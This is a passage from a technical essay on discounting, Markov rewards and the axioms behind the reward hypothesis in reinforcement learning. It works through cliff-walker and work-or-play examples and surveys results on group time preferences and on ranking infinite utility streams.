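The cliff walker satisfies all seven axioms, so the fault lies in the fixed-γ model. Pitis derives a more general one from dynamic consistency. Fix a state s and an action a, and consider all the plans that the agent could follow afterwards. We can score each plan by its utility before the action, U(s, a, plan), or by its expected utility from the next state s′. Dynamic consistency requires both scores to rank the plans in the same way, including lotteries over plans. But utilities that represent the same ranking of lotteries can differ only in their zero and unit, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. So there must be a constant R and a positive constant Γ such that

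U(s, a, plan) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × the expected U(s′, plan).

This looks like the Bellman equation, but the discount factor Γ is now a conversion rate between two utility scales. Γ can't depend on the plan, because the same conversion has to work for every plan. But the argument doesn't require Γ to be the same for every state and action.

On the cliff, two routes are enough to find R and Γ for staying on the high path. Staying forever gives 50 = R + 50Γ, and staying once before going down gives 60 = R + 70Γ, so Γ = 0.5 and R = 25. For staying on the middle path, the equations are 0 = R + 0Γ and 70 = R + 80Γ, so R = 0 and Γ = 0.875. The table compares the failed model with one set of numbers that fits all the routes.

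| Move | Reward with fixed γ = 0.9 | R in the general model | Γ in the general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the low path | 10 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Middle to low | −10 | −10 | 0.9 |
| Stay on the middle path | −2 | 0 | 0.875 |
| High to middle | −2 | −2 | 0.9 |
| Stay on the high path | −3 | 25 | 0.5 |

The agent in the last section, whose discount factor changed as it aged, applied its current factor to the whole future, so its weights on two later dates could change relative to each other. The cliff walker, by contrast, always applies the same factor to the same move, whether the move is next or a hundred steps away. Taking a step divides all its remaining weights by a single number, which is the rescaling that Lattimore and Hutter's theorem allows.

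### A discount factor above 1

Γ can even be greater than 1, which means that after the step the agent cares more about what follows than it did before. Suppose the high path is slippery, so that an agent that tries to stay on it slides down to the middle path half the time. Keep the reward of 25 for trying to stay, but raise Γ for that move from 0.5 to 1.2. If the agent stays on the high path until it slips and then goes straight down to the low one, its utility X satisfies

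X = 25 + 1.2 × (½X + ½ × 80),

which gives X = 182.5. The result is finite because the agent has only an even chance of staying up at each step, so the expected weight on being on the high path changes by a factor of 1.2 × ½ = 0.6. If the chance of staying up were 5/6 or more, the weight would never shrink and the utility would be infinite.

Earlier, Meyer (1976) and Epstein (1983) derived the same equation but concluded that Γ can't exceed 1. They assumed that the agent assigns a utility to every possible history and that these utilities are bounded. Suppose a step has Γ = 1.2. Repeating it forever gives a finite total only if its reward is zero. But then putting 50 copies of the step in front of a history worth 5 gives a history worth 5 × 1.2⁵⁰, or about 45,000, and adding more copies pushes the utility past any bound.

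Pitis replies that a rational agent doesn't need to have preferences over histories that can't happen. For example, a chess program has no reason to evaluate a game in which it plays the same opening move forever. On the slippery cliff, staying on the high path forever has probability zero, so its infinite total isn't a problem.

The reply works, but it ties the agent's preferences to its environment. If someone repaired the high path so that the agent never slipped, staying there would have infinite utility and the agent would violate horizon continuity. A designer who wants the same preferences to work in new environments therefore has a reason to keep Γ below 1.

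Economists often use discount factors that vary with the state of the economy and sometimes exceed 1. Stachurski and Zhang (2019), in *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting*, mention a model of government spending in which a shock raises the factor to 1.02. They show that the usual methods still work under "eventual discounting", which requires that, for some number of steps, the expected product of the discount factors is below 1 whatever the starting state. If each step's factor is independently 1.02 or 0.96 with equal probability, the average is 0.99 and the condition holds. Given some regularity conditions, an optimal policy then exists and repeatedly applying the Bellman equation finds it, although a single application may increase the error. The agent in this paper can't influence its own discount factor, but *Dynamic Programming* (2024) covers factors that depend on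 the agent's action and the state it leads to.

### A model that is right only about the best policy

The fixed-γ model is still good for something. Pitis proves that, for any γ below 1, exactly one reward function gives the right value to acting optimally and to making any single move before acting optimally:

R(s, a) = U\*(s, a) − γ × the expected U\*(s′),

where U\* is the utility of acting optimally from then on. On the cliff, this formula gives the failed model in the table above. An agent that maximises its rewards goes straight down to the low path, as it should.

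The model is wrong about every policy that makes longer-lasting mistakes. Staying on the high path forever gives 50, 20 less than the best route from there, and staying on the middle path forever gives 0, 80 less than the best route from there. In the model, both fall short by exactly 100. Pitis shows that the true losses are always a linear function of the losses in the model, but the multipliers depend on the policy, so a policy with a smaller loss in the model may have a larger true loss.

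This matters if the agent can't find the best policy. Suppose it starts on the high path and hasn't discovered that it can step down from the middle path to the low one. It then chooses between staying up, which is worth 50, and moving to the middle path forever, which is worth −2. In the model, these options have values of −30 and −20, so the agent steps down and does 52 worse than if it had stayed up. Every learning agent compares imperfect policies on the way to a good one, and Pitis suggests that people's goals may be so complex that no agent will ever act on them perfectly.

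The same gap limits what we can infer from watching an agent. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) points out that a reward of 1 for following a particular deterministic policy that depends on the current state, and −1 for departing from it, is enough to produce that policy. But this reward doesn't distinguish worse departures from better ones. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies Pitis's approach to agents that choose at random but are more likely to pick better options. It derives a standard formula for the probabilities from conditions on how choices respond to irrelevant alternatives, but it assumes that having a choice is valuable in itself.

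Pitis suggests two remedies. A designer could give the agent Γ as a second signal alongside its reward. This would be hard to do accurately, because raising a discount factor from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant stream of rewards by 11%. Alternatively, the agent could first choose among broad goals and then use a separate fixed-γ model to pursue that goal.

### When a reward for each step is enough

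These results bear on the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004. The hypothesis is that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. If it is true, designers can express any goal by choosing the right rewards.

The hypothesis is easy to make true if rewards can depend on the whole history. Given any utility function over histories, let the reward for each step be the amount by which that step changes the utility of the history so far. The agent from the opening section that wants a bell to ring exactly once would get 1 for the first ring and −1 for the second. But in general the agent would need a perfect memory to calculate this reward. It is harder to determine when a Markov reward is enough.

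Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add one axiom, "memorylessness", to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four. Under this axiom, putting the same past in front of two possible futures doesn't change which future the agent prefers. They prove that preferences over finite histories satisfy all five axioms if and only if each transition has a reward and a positive multiplier on everything that follows. This is Pitis's equation, derived from simpler premises. To get plain sums of rewards, with every multiplier equal to 1, they need a stronger axiom called "additivity", which implies that an agent can improve each part of a history without knowing the other parts.

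Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, replace memorylessness with an axiom that contains the discount factor. Let t be a transition, and let A and B be two possible futures. Their axiom, "temporal γ-indifference", makes the agent indifferent between two lotteries:

- t followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ), and B otherwise
- t followed by B with probability 1/(1 + γ), and A otherwise

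With γ = 1, both lotteries are fair coin tosses. Suppose A is worth 10, B is worth 2 and the transition t has a reward of r. The first lottery is worth ½(r + 10) + ½ × 2 = 6 + r/2, and the second is worth ½(r + 2) + ½ × 10 = 6 + r/2. The agent doesn't mind which future t delays, even though it much prefers A. An agent with γ = 0.9 would value the same coin tosses at 5.5 + r/2 and 5.9 + r/2, so it would rather delay the worse future. It would be indifferent if the odds were 10 to 9 in favour of the branch with the delay. An observer can therefore work out the agent's discount factor from the odds at which it is indifferent.

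Bowling and colleagues prove that this axiom and von Neumann and Morgenstern's four are together necessary and sufficient for a Markov reward, with a discount factor between 0 and 1 for each transition. If the factor can be any positive number, their axiom is equivalent to memorylessness. If it is always 1, the axiom is equivalent to additivity.

| | Pitis | Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Bowling and colleagues |
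|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent ranks | Starting states with policies | Finite histories in a Markov environment | Finite histories in any environment |
| Main condition on time | Dynamic consistency | Memorylessness | Temporal γ-indifference |
| Discount factor | Positive, with long-run discounting | Positive | Between 0 and 1 |
| Endless futures | Horizon continuity | Assume that the totals converge | Prefer the policy that is eventually always ahead |

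The cliff walker has a Markov reward in the sense of all three theorems, because they allow the discount factor to vary. A fixed γ requires the axiom to hold with the same odds for every transition, a condition that *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) calls "fixed discount indifference". The cliff walker fails this condition because it needs odds of 2 to 1 for a step on the high path and 8 to 7 for a step on the middle one.

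The theorem doesn't show that anyone's goals satisfy the axioms. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the theorem given its axioms, but argues that open-ended evolution is a different kind of goal-directed behaviour from the one the reward hypothesis describes.

### Preferences over policies and preferences that need memory

Some goals seem to be about how an agent behaves. For example, a designer might divide policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that some of these divisions can't be expressed by any Markov reward. They also give efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward or show that none exists.

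In one of their counterexamples, two policies behave identically because they differ only in a state the agent never reaches, but the designer accepts just one of them. Pitis's fifth axiom rules out this preference, and so do Bowling and colleagues, because they derive preferences over policies from the histories the policies produce. This seems right if the designer cares only about what happens. But these frameworks can't represent the goal of a designer who also cares how the agent would act in an emergency that never happens.

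Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe Bowling and colleagues' rule for linking histories to policies as one natural choice among several. The rule can also fail to rank two policies, even though the agent can rank any two histories. This happens if one policy's total reward alternates forever between 1 and 0 and another's stays at 0.5, because neither is ever permanently ahead.

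The other counterexample involves memory. An agent alternates between two rooms and presses a red or a blue button in each, and the designer wants it to press different colours. Red then blue must be preferred to red then red, so blue must have a higher reward in the second room. But blue then red must also be preferred to blue then blue, so red must have a higher reward there. No fixed-γ Markov reward can meet both requirements. Bowling and colleagues attribute this to a violation of temporal γ-indifference, since the agent's preference between the later buttons depends on the earlier one. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that a "reward machine", a small automaton that keeps track of relevant events, can express this goal.

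To determine how much memory an agent needs, Pitis proposes treating two histories as the same state if they end in the same place and the agent ranks all continuations alike after both, but this may produce infinitely many states. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, solves a version of the problem for a fixed number of periods. He merges two histories if they have the same physical state, the agent is indifferent between them under every common continuation, and they remain equivalent after any common next step. He proves that this gives the smallest memory that still allows the agent to evaluate plans recursively. His version of dynamic consistency requires the agent to prefer one plan to another now if it would prefer that plan after seeing the next state, whichever state that is.

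### Doubts about completeness, independence and continuity

Adding memory to the state doesn't help if the preferences violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's own conditions. The most familiar objection is to completeness, since someone may have no preference between two options without being indifferent between them. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as values that may be impossible to compare.

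Independence fails for agents that maximise one quantity subject to a limit on another. Suppose a delivery robot maximises its expected income but can use at most 1 unit of energy on average. Plan A earns 3 and uses 2 units, and plan B earns 1 and uses 1 unit. The robot prefers B, because A breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot follows a given plan or stays at home, which earns and uses nothing. On average, the mixture with A earns 1.5 and uses 1 unit, and the mixture with B earns 0.5 and uses half a unit. Both are within the limit, so the robot prefers the mixture with A. Bowling and colleagues show that such constrained objectives can also violate continuity.

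Whether this is a problem with the robot's preferences or with the axiom depends on why the limit exists. If it exists only because energy costs money, the designer would do better to replace it with a price per unit, which would satisfy independence. If it is a legal quota on average use, the robot's preferences make sense as they are.

Aversion to risk creates a related problem. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses another reward of 0 or 1. If it dislikes variance enough, it will choose the opposite of what it got, so that the total is always 1. With a fair coin, it prefers this to always choosing 1 if it subtracts more than 2 from the expected total for each unit of variance. Bowling and colleagues suggest adding the first reward to the state. A Markov reward can then produce the right behaviour, but it still can't represent the agent's full ranking of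 lotteries, because variance isn't an average over outcomes, so penalizing it violates independence.

Continuity has had the most attention since 2023. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, study an agent for which one outcome is infinitely bad. No finite reward would make it accept even a one-in-a-million chance of this outcome. If it prefers one safe outcome to another, no gamble between the better one and the disaster is exactly as good to it as the worse one, which violates continuity. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that an agent that meets the other three conditions still maximises expected utility, but its utility may be a list of numbers that it compares in order, like the letters of words in a dictionary. Shakerinava and colleagues show that a single infinitely bad outcome requires a list of two. The agent first compares the probabilities of avoiding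 disaster, and compares ordinary utility only if these are exactly equal. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that rewards with several components can also pick out any set of deterministic policies, including the set in the two-room example.

With memorylessness, each step in Shakerinava and colleagues' model has a list of rewards and a matrix as its discount factor. They prove that some optimal policy depends only on the current state and never needs to randomise, whereas an agent with constraints may have to randomise. Their proof assumes that every diagonal entry of the matrix is below 1, so it doesn't directly cover the two-number model, where the entry for safety is exactly 1 until the run ends because a disaster is equally bad whenever it happens. An agent in this model is perfectly patient about safety, whatever its discount factor for ordinary rewards.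 If every action carries a slightly different risk, it will choose on safety alone.

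## One agent serving two aims with different patience

Geometric discounting keeps plans stable for an agent with one aim, but an agent with two aims can lose that stability even if it discounts each of them geometrically. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of an agent that can play or work each day. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, because the agent cares much less about future play than about playing today. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9, because its benefits come later anyway. The agent values a plan by adding the discounted value of its play to the discounted value of its work.

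| Plan | Value to play | Value to work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play for one day, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play for one day and then work forever. On the first day, the agent values play at 0.5 today and 0.25 tomorrow, and work at 0.3 today and 0.27 tomorrow, so it plays and intends to work from tomorrow. But the next day, it again values immediate play at 0.5 and immediate work at 0.3, so it puts off work again. It does this every day and so always plays, which is the worst of the four plans.

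Choosing a different reward wouldn't help. The agent's world has only one state, and every MDP has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. Whatever Markov reward and discount factor a designer picks, either always playing or always working will be at least as good as playing once and then working.

### Why the discount factors have to be equal

Pitis shows that the problem is general. He makes four assumptions:

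- Each aim, and the agent as a whole, ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- Each aim, and the agent as a whole, is dynamically consistent, like the cliff walker.
- If every aim is indifferent between two prospects, the agent is too (Pareto indifference).
- The agent can combine any set of aims, however much they conflict, and every aim has some influence on the result.

If there are at least three policies, none of which is a mixture of the other two, no agent can satisfy all four conditions. This holds even if discount factors vary between states, as in the cliff example. Pareto indifference is a weak condition because it doesn't require the agent to follow a unanimous preference. Pitis chose it so that an agent serving several people could override a sociopath when everyone else is indifferent.

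The proof uses a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. If the aims and the agent all rank lotteries by expected utility and Pareto indifference holds, then the agent's utility is a weighted sum of the aims' utilities, plus a constant. If two prospects have the same value to every aim, the agent must be indifferent between them, so its utility depends only on those values. Because the agent also maximises expected utility, it must value a half-and-half gamble between two prospects at the average of their values, and only a weighted sum plus a constant has this property for all gambles. The weights are the same in every state and for every policy.

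Now suppose that the agent is about to take some action and will then follow one of two plans. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the amounts by which the first plan is better for each aim, measured after the action. Before the action, each aim discounts its own difference, so by Harsanyi's theorem the total difference for the agent is

w₁γ₁Δ₁ + w₂γ₂Δ₂.

But the agent is dynamically consistent, so the recursive equation from the last section applies to it as well. It must discount the combined difference by a single factor γ, which gives

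γ(w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂).

The two expressions must be equal for every pair of plans. If two plans are equally good for the second aim, Δ₂ is zero and γ must equal γ₁. If they are equally good for the first aim, γ must equal γ₂. An agent can therefore combine the aims only if they have the same discount factor.

The work and play example contains both kinds of pair. Playing once and then always working is worth 0.5 to the play aim, and so is working once and then always playing. To the work aim, these plans are worth 2.7 and 0.3. Because they differ only on the work aim, adding the same first day to both multiplies the difference in their total value by 0.9. The second pair is playing once and then always working, and a gamble with a 90% chance of always working and a 10% chance of always playing. Both are worth 2.7 to the work aim, but they are worth 0.5 and 0.1 to the play aim. Adding the same first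 day to these two multiplies the difference by 0.5, so no single γ fits both pairs.

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the same probabilities apply to all the aims. This causes no problem when the aims are one person's motives, but two people may disagree about what will happen as well as about how patient to be. Pitis suggests applying the agent's own probabilities to everyone's preferences. He also asks whether an "objective" time preference could be used in the same way, which would remove the impossibility, but he doesn't propose one.

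### Keeping count of the days

Pitis solves this by letting the weights on the aims depend on the agent's history. After each step, the agent multiplies each aim's weight by that aim's discount factor. If both weights are 1 on the first day, play has a weight of 0.5 on the second day and work has a weight of 0.9. Playing again before starting work is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, and starting work at once is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent starts work as it planned.

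To do this, the agent only needs to remember one extra number for each aim, not its whole history. If its overall discount factor is 0.9, the reward for work stays at 0.3, while the reward for play is multiplied by 5/9 each day, falling from 0.5 to 0.28 and then 0.15. These rewards are not Markov in the original one-state world, but they become Markov if the state includes the extra numbers. The theorem doesn't determine the overall discount factor. Changing it doesn't affect how the agent ranks plans that start from the same history, but it does affect how the agent compares situations with different histories. Pitis regards choosing it as a question of values and warns against accepting a method just because it seems to work.

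With constant discount factors, the extra numbers depend only on how much time has passed. The weight of play halves each day whether the agent plays or works, so an agent that worked on the first day by mistake would not make up for it by playing on the second. This agent is like the hyperbolic discounter who keeps counting from the original day 0. The numbers depend on what the agent has done only if the discount factors do.

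The drawback is that the first day's preferences determine the choices on every later day. By the eleventh day, play has only 0.3% as much weight as work, although playing that day would be as enjoyable as it was on the first. Pitis calls this a "first-period dictatorship". Treating each day's agent as a separate generation and giving every generation some positive weight doesn't solve the problem if their utilities are bounded, because the preferences of some finite number of early generations would still determine every choice.

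An agent that insists on treating all days alike also gives up an improvement that would leave no day's agent worse off. The best policy that ignores the date is always to work, which is worth 3.0 to the agent on each day. If the agent instead plays on the first day only, that day's agent gets 3.2 and every later one still gets 3.0.

### Letting the first day's plan expire

Pitis proposes two compromises. The first is "N-step commitment", in which the agent keeps its changing weights for N steps and then resets them. The first day's agent loses little because it hardly cares about the distant future. After one day of play and 30 days of work, it already has more than the 3.0 it could get from always working. With N = 10, the agent plays every tenth day, which is worth about 3.04 to the first day's agent instead of 3.20. However, the agent is inconsistent at each reset, when it discards the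 old plan, and the first day's preferences still determine what it does within each block.

The second compromise is "historical discounting", in which old commitments fade gradually. At each step, the agent updates the number for each aim by the rule

new number = η × (old number × γᵢ/γ) + (1 − η) × the aim's current starting weight,

where γᵢ is the aim's discount factor, γ is the agent's overall factor and η is between 0 and 1. With η = 1 the agent never forgets, and with η = 0 it is the original procrastinator. If γ is 0.9, the agent in the example plays whenever the number for play is above 0.6. For η above 0.9, the number is already below 0.6 on the second day, so the agent plays once and then works forever. For η between 0.6 and 0.9 it plays for a few more days first, and below 0.6 it never starts work. A weak memory can therefore be as bad as none.

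This method also lets the agent respond when its tastes change. In Pitis's example, the agent's impatient taste for play is gradually replaced over the first ten days by a taste for occasional play. The new aim has a discount factor of 0.9 and gives a reward of 0.5 for a day of play only if the agent hasn't played in the previous nine days.

| η | What the agent does | Value to the first day's agent |
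|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 days, then every 10 days | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

With η = 0.98, the first day's agent loses almost nothing. The later agents get what they want, but only after 50 days of work. No plan is completely binding under this rule, and someone has to choose η.

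### Constantine and Patience

Economists have studied the same problem in groups. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, imagine a household in which Constantine has a discount factor of 0.5 and Patience has one of 0.8. They choose the option with the highest total utility. Ten units today are worth 10 to each, or 20 in total, and 15 units tomorrow are worth 7.5 + 12 = 19.5, so they take the 10. If both payments come a day later, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they prefer to wait for the 15. The household is biased towards the present although neither member is.

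Jackson and Yariv prove that a group that respects unanimous preferences and is time-consistent must use the discount factor of one of its members. If the members' discount factors are all different, that member is a dictator. A group that averages the factors can reject a project that every member wants. Suppose one member has a factor of 0.5, the other has 0.9 and the group uses 0.7. A project that pays 47 now, costs 140 next year and pays 100 the year after is worth 2 to each member but −2 to the group. The impatient member values the project mainly for the early payment and the patient one mainly for the late payment, but at 0.7 the two payments together are worth less than the cost.

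Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that this definition of time consistency is too strict. It combines Halevy's condition of stationarity with an unstated assumption of invariance, and a group can violate both and still keep to its plans. Millner and Heal show that a group keeps to its plans exactly when each member's weight after τ periods is proportional to their starting weight times their discount factor to the power τ. This is Pitis's rule for constant discount factors. So a group can be consistent, but only if its preferences depend on the date.

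The objection also applies to Jackson and Yariv's experiments, in which people chose payments for two other people. The experimenters set the recipients' discount factors through the exchange rates for coloured tokens. Three quarters of these "social planners" showed a bias towards the present, and fewer than 2% were consistent by the experiments' definition. But as Millner and Heal point out, nobody had to return to a choice after the first payment. The results are therefore good evidence that people take both recipients' patience into account, but they don't show whether the planners would have abandoned a plan.

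### How an average becomes patient

Suppose a group gives equal weight to two members who value each payment equally but have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9. The group's weight on a payment after t steps is then the average of 0.5ᵗ and 0.9ᵗ.

| Delay t | Group's weight | Discount factor for the next step | Patient member's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.700 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.757 | 64% |
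| 2 | 0.530 | 0.806 | 76% |
| 5 | 0.311 | 0.880 | 95% |
| 10 | 0.175 | 0.899 | 99.7% |

The group's discount factor for the next step is the average of 0.5 and 0.9, weighted by the shares in the last column. At long delays the impatient member has almost no weight, so the group discounts each further step almost exactly as the patient member does, but its weight on the distant future stays at about half the patient member's. The ratio between successive weights changes with the delay, so a group that starts again from this curve every day will fail Lattimore and Hutter's test. Jackson and Yariv note that if discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight at delay t is 1/(1 + t), a hyperbolic curve.

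Weitzman's *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998) applies the same mathematics to one planner who doesn't know the right discount rate. He argues that the planner should average the discount factors rather than the rates. If the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, the average weight on a payment in 100 years is 0.187, which corresponds to a constant rate of about 1.7%. Discounting at the average rate of 3% would give a weight of only 0.05. As the delay grows, the effective rate falls towards the lowest possible rate.

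For *Gamma Discounting*, Weitzman (2001) asked 2,160 economists for their preferred discount rate. The average answer was 3.96%, with a standard deviation of 2.94%. If a gamma distribution describes the answers, the effective rate starts at 3.96% and falls to about 1.2% after a century, even though every economist favours a constant rate.

Averaging future values seems to give the opposite result. Over 100 years, 1 unit grows to 2.7 units at 1% or 148 units at 5%. The average is about 76, which corresponds to a rate of 4.3%, and this rate rises with the delay. Gollier and Weitzman (2009), in *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted When Discount Rates are Uncertain?*, explain that both calculations ignore how much an extra unit of consumption is worth in each scenario. In their model, where the return on capital is uncertain but permanent, both methods give the same rate once the planner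 takes this into account, and that rate declines towards the lowest possible one.

Uncertainty and disagreement produce the same curve, but they affect the stability of plans differently. In Gollier and Weitzman's model, the planner learns the true rate just after deciding whether to invest. A planner who then regrets the decision is responding to new information, which isn't inconsistent. Constantine and Patience may never learn anything that settles their disagreement. The survey could be an example of either, depending on whether the economists disagree about facts or values.

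### An assistant with several users

Pitis mentions a household robot that serves a couple, and AI systems that serve several generations. The designer could impose one discount factor on everybody. This makes plans stable and the reward Markov, but it can badly misrepresent what people want. If one person wanted the play in the opening example and another wanted the work, any shared factor would leave the assistant comparing 0.5 with 0.3 every day, so it would always play. Giving work more weight could make the assistant work every day, but no choice of weights would make it play only on the first day.

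Alternatively, the assistant could keep the changing weights. Millner and Heal make a good case for this when the users stay the same. In their example, 60-year-old twins, impatient Ada and patient Bertha, inherit a fortune. A consistent planner divides it equally and doesn't intervene again. A planner with the same preferences at every date returns ten years later, when Ada has spent much more, and takes some of Bertha's savings to make their shares equal again. Most people would find this unfair to Bertha. An assistant that acted like the second planner would also give its patient users a reason to demand more at the start.

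The case is weaker when the users change. Suppose an impatient user joins on the eleventh day. If the assistant gives this user only the 0.3% that remains of the impatient side's influence, the user has less say because of benefits that somebody else enjoyed. If it gives the user a full share, the original plan is no longer protected from revision. Millner and Heal give the example of a country that discovers oil and lets each generation decide how much to extract. They expect each generation to follow its own views, which makes the long-run plan unstable, but they don't claim that this is right. Historical discounting is a compromise. With η = 0.9 and the numbers from the opening example, the impatient side's influence settles at 20% of the patient side's instead of falling to zero.

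A designer who accepts unstable plans still has to decide how the assistant should choose each day. Majority voting can fail even on a single day. Suppose three users have discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the assistant can deliver benefits over three days in one of three ways:

| Benefits on days 1, 2 and 3 | Value at γ = 0 | Value at γ = 0.5 | Value at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
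| B: 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| C: 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

Majority preferences can form a cycle, where one majority prefers B to A, another prefers C to B, and a third prefers A to C. Jackson and Yariv prove that some set of options produces such a cycle unless more than half of the voters share a discount factor.

Adding up the users' utilities avoids cycles but keeps the bias towards the present. Dong-Xuan and Bich (2024) propose a more cautious rule in *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting*. The planner values a project at each discount factor, adds a penalty that is larger for factors it trusts less, and judges the project by the lowest result. If it fully trusts 0.5 and 0.9 and excludes all other factors, it will refuse to give up 1 now for 1.5 at the next step, because at 0.5 the later 1.5 is worth only 0.75 now. Dong-Xuan and Bich acknowledge that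 a planner who follows this rule is also time-inconsistent.

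## A perfectly patient agent comparing endless futures

An agent could avoid conflicts between discount factors by giving every day the same weight. Its plans would stay stable, but its total reward may be infinite, so it needs another way to compare endless streams of reward.

Suppose one stream pays 1 on every even day and another pays 1 only on every fourth day. The fourth-day stream is clearly worse, because it never pays more than the even-day stream and pays less on days 2, 6, 10 and so on. But it is also a rearrangement of the even-day stream. We can move the payment on day 2 to day 4, the one on day 4 to day 8, the one on day 6 to day 12 and so on, then fill the remaining days with the infinitely many zeros from the odd days. An agent that doesn't care when rewards arrive must therefore be indifferent between the two streams, so it can't also prefer every stream that pays more on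 some days and never pays less.

Economists usually avoid this contradiction by allowing only rearrangements that are compatible with preferring more to less (Lauwers 2009, *Ordering infinite utility streams*). The most common rule, finite anonymity, makes an agent indifferent to any rearrangement of finitely many days. No such rearrangement turns the even-day stream into the fourth-day one. *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* (Lauwers 2009) also considers a stronger rule, which allows infinitely many changes as long as payments stay within blocks of some fixed length. Under this rule, 1, 0, 1, 0, … is as good as 0, 1, 0, 1, …, but the even-day stream still can't be rearranged into the fourth-day one because the number of payments in each block can't change.

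Preferring more to less also has several versions. Strong Pareto requires the agent to strictly prefer one stream to another if the first gives more on at least one day and no less on any other. Weak Pareto requires this only if the first gives more on every day.

### Five axioms that lead to discounting

The economist Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that an agent may have to be impatient even if nobody assumes that it is. He derived a preference for earlier satisfaction, at least for broad classes of consumption plans, from postulates that include continuity, sensitivity and stationarity. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, sets out a version from 1972 with five axioms for a complete ranking of bounded streams:

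- Continuity: a small change to a stream can't drastically change its place in the ranking. The size of a change is the largest difference it makes on any one day.
- Sensitivity: at least one change to the first day alone makes a stream better.
- Independence: the ranking of outcomes on day 1, on days 1 and 2 together, or from day 2 onwards doesn't depend on what happens on the other days.
- Stationarity: if two streams have the same first day, removing it and moving everything else one day earlier doesn't change their ranking.
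- Monotonicity: a stream that is at least as good on every day is at least as good overall.

Koopmans proved that any ranking with all five properties can be represented by a discounted sum, u(x₁) + γu(x₂) + γ²u(x₃) + …, with γ strictly between 0 and 1. The five properties don't determine the exact value of γ.

Continuity rules out γ = 1. Suppose an agent weighs all days equally, and we offer it a loss of 1 today followed by a gain of 0.001 on every later day. The total gain exceeds the loss after 1,001 days, so the agent accepts. It would also accept any smaller positive daily gain. As the daily gain shrinks towards zero, the offer approaches a plain loss of 1. By continuity, the agent would have to find a plain loss of 1 at least as good as no loss.

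Continuity is therefore more controversial than it looks. Under it, a gain of 0.001 per day counts as a small change however long the gain lasts, whereas a perfectly patient agent would value it above any single payment. Independence is also a strong assumption, which Koopmans regarded as convenient rather than realistic. The agent that wants a bell to ring exactly once violates it. The 1960 paper assumes less independence than the 1972 version, as does a 1964 sequel by Koopmans, Peter Diamond and Richard Williamson. They showed that, on a suitable scale of utility, delaying two plans by one period never increases the difference between them.

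### No utility function for perfect patience

Diamond proved in 1965 that the conflict remains without assuming independence or stationarity. He showed that no complete and transitive ranking of streams of payoffs between 0 and 1 satisfies continuity, strong Pareto and finite anonymity. According to Lauwers, Diamond credited the result to Menahem Yaari.

We can see why from a stream that starts with a payoff of 0 and then has a block of n days for each positive whole number n, with payoffs of 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. The block for n = 100 has payoffs of 0.01, 0.02, …, 1. Suppose we move the 1 from the end of this block to the first day of the stream, move the 0 to the start of the block, and shift the block's other 99 payoffs one day later. The first day gains 1 and each of the 100 days in the block loses 0.01. By finite anonymity, the agent is indifferent to this change. The same is true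 for the block with n = 1,000, where each day loses only 0.001. As n grows, the loss on each day approaches zero, so by continuity the agent must be indifferent to gaining 1 on the first day with no loss on any other day, but strong Pareto requires it to prefer that gain.

In 2003, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra dropped the continuity requirement and asked only for a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every stream. They proved that no utility function satisfies both strong Pareto and finite anonymity, even if every payoff is 0 or 1. The proof pairs each day with a different fraction between 0 and 1. Each real number r between 0 and 1 then defines a stream that pays 1 on the days whose fractions are below r. Adding one more payment must raise the stream's utility, leaving a gap on the number line between the old and new values. A larger r gives a stream with infinitely many extra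 payments, so its gap must lie entirely above the gap for the smaller r. Every real number between 0 and 1 therefore has a separate gap. Each gap contains a fraction, but there are not enough fractions for every real number to have its own.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions guarantee a utility function, so an agent that satisfies them when comparing lotteries over endless streams can't also satisfy both strong Pareto and finite anonymity.

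### A ranking that nobody can write down

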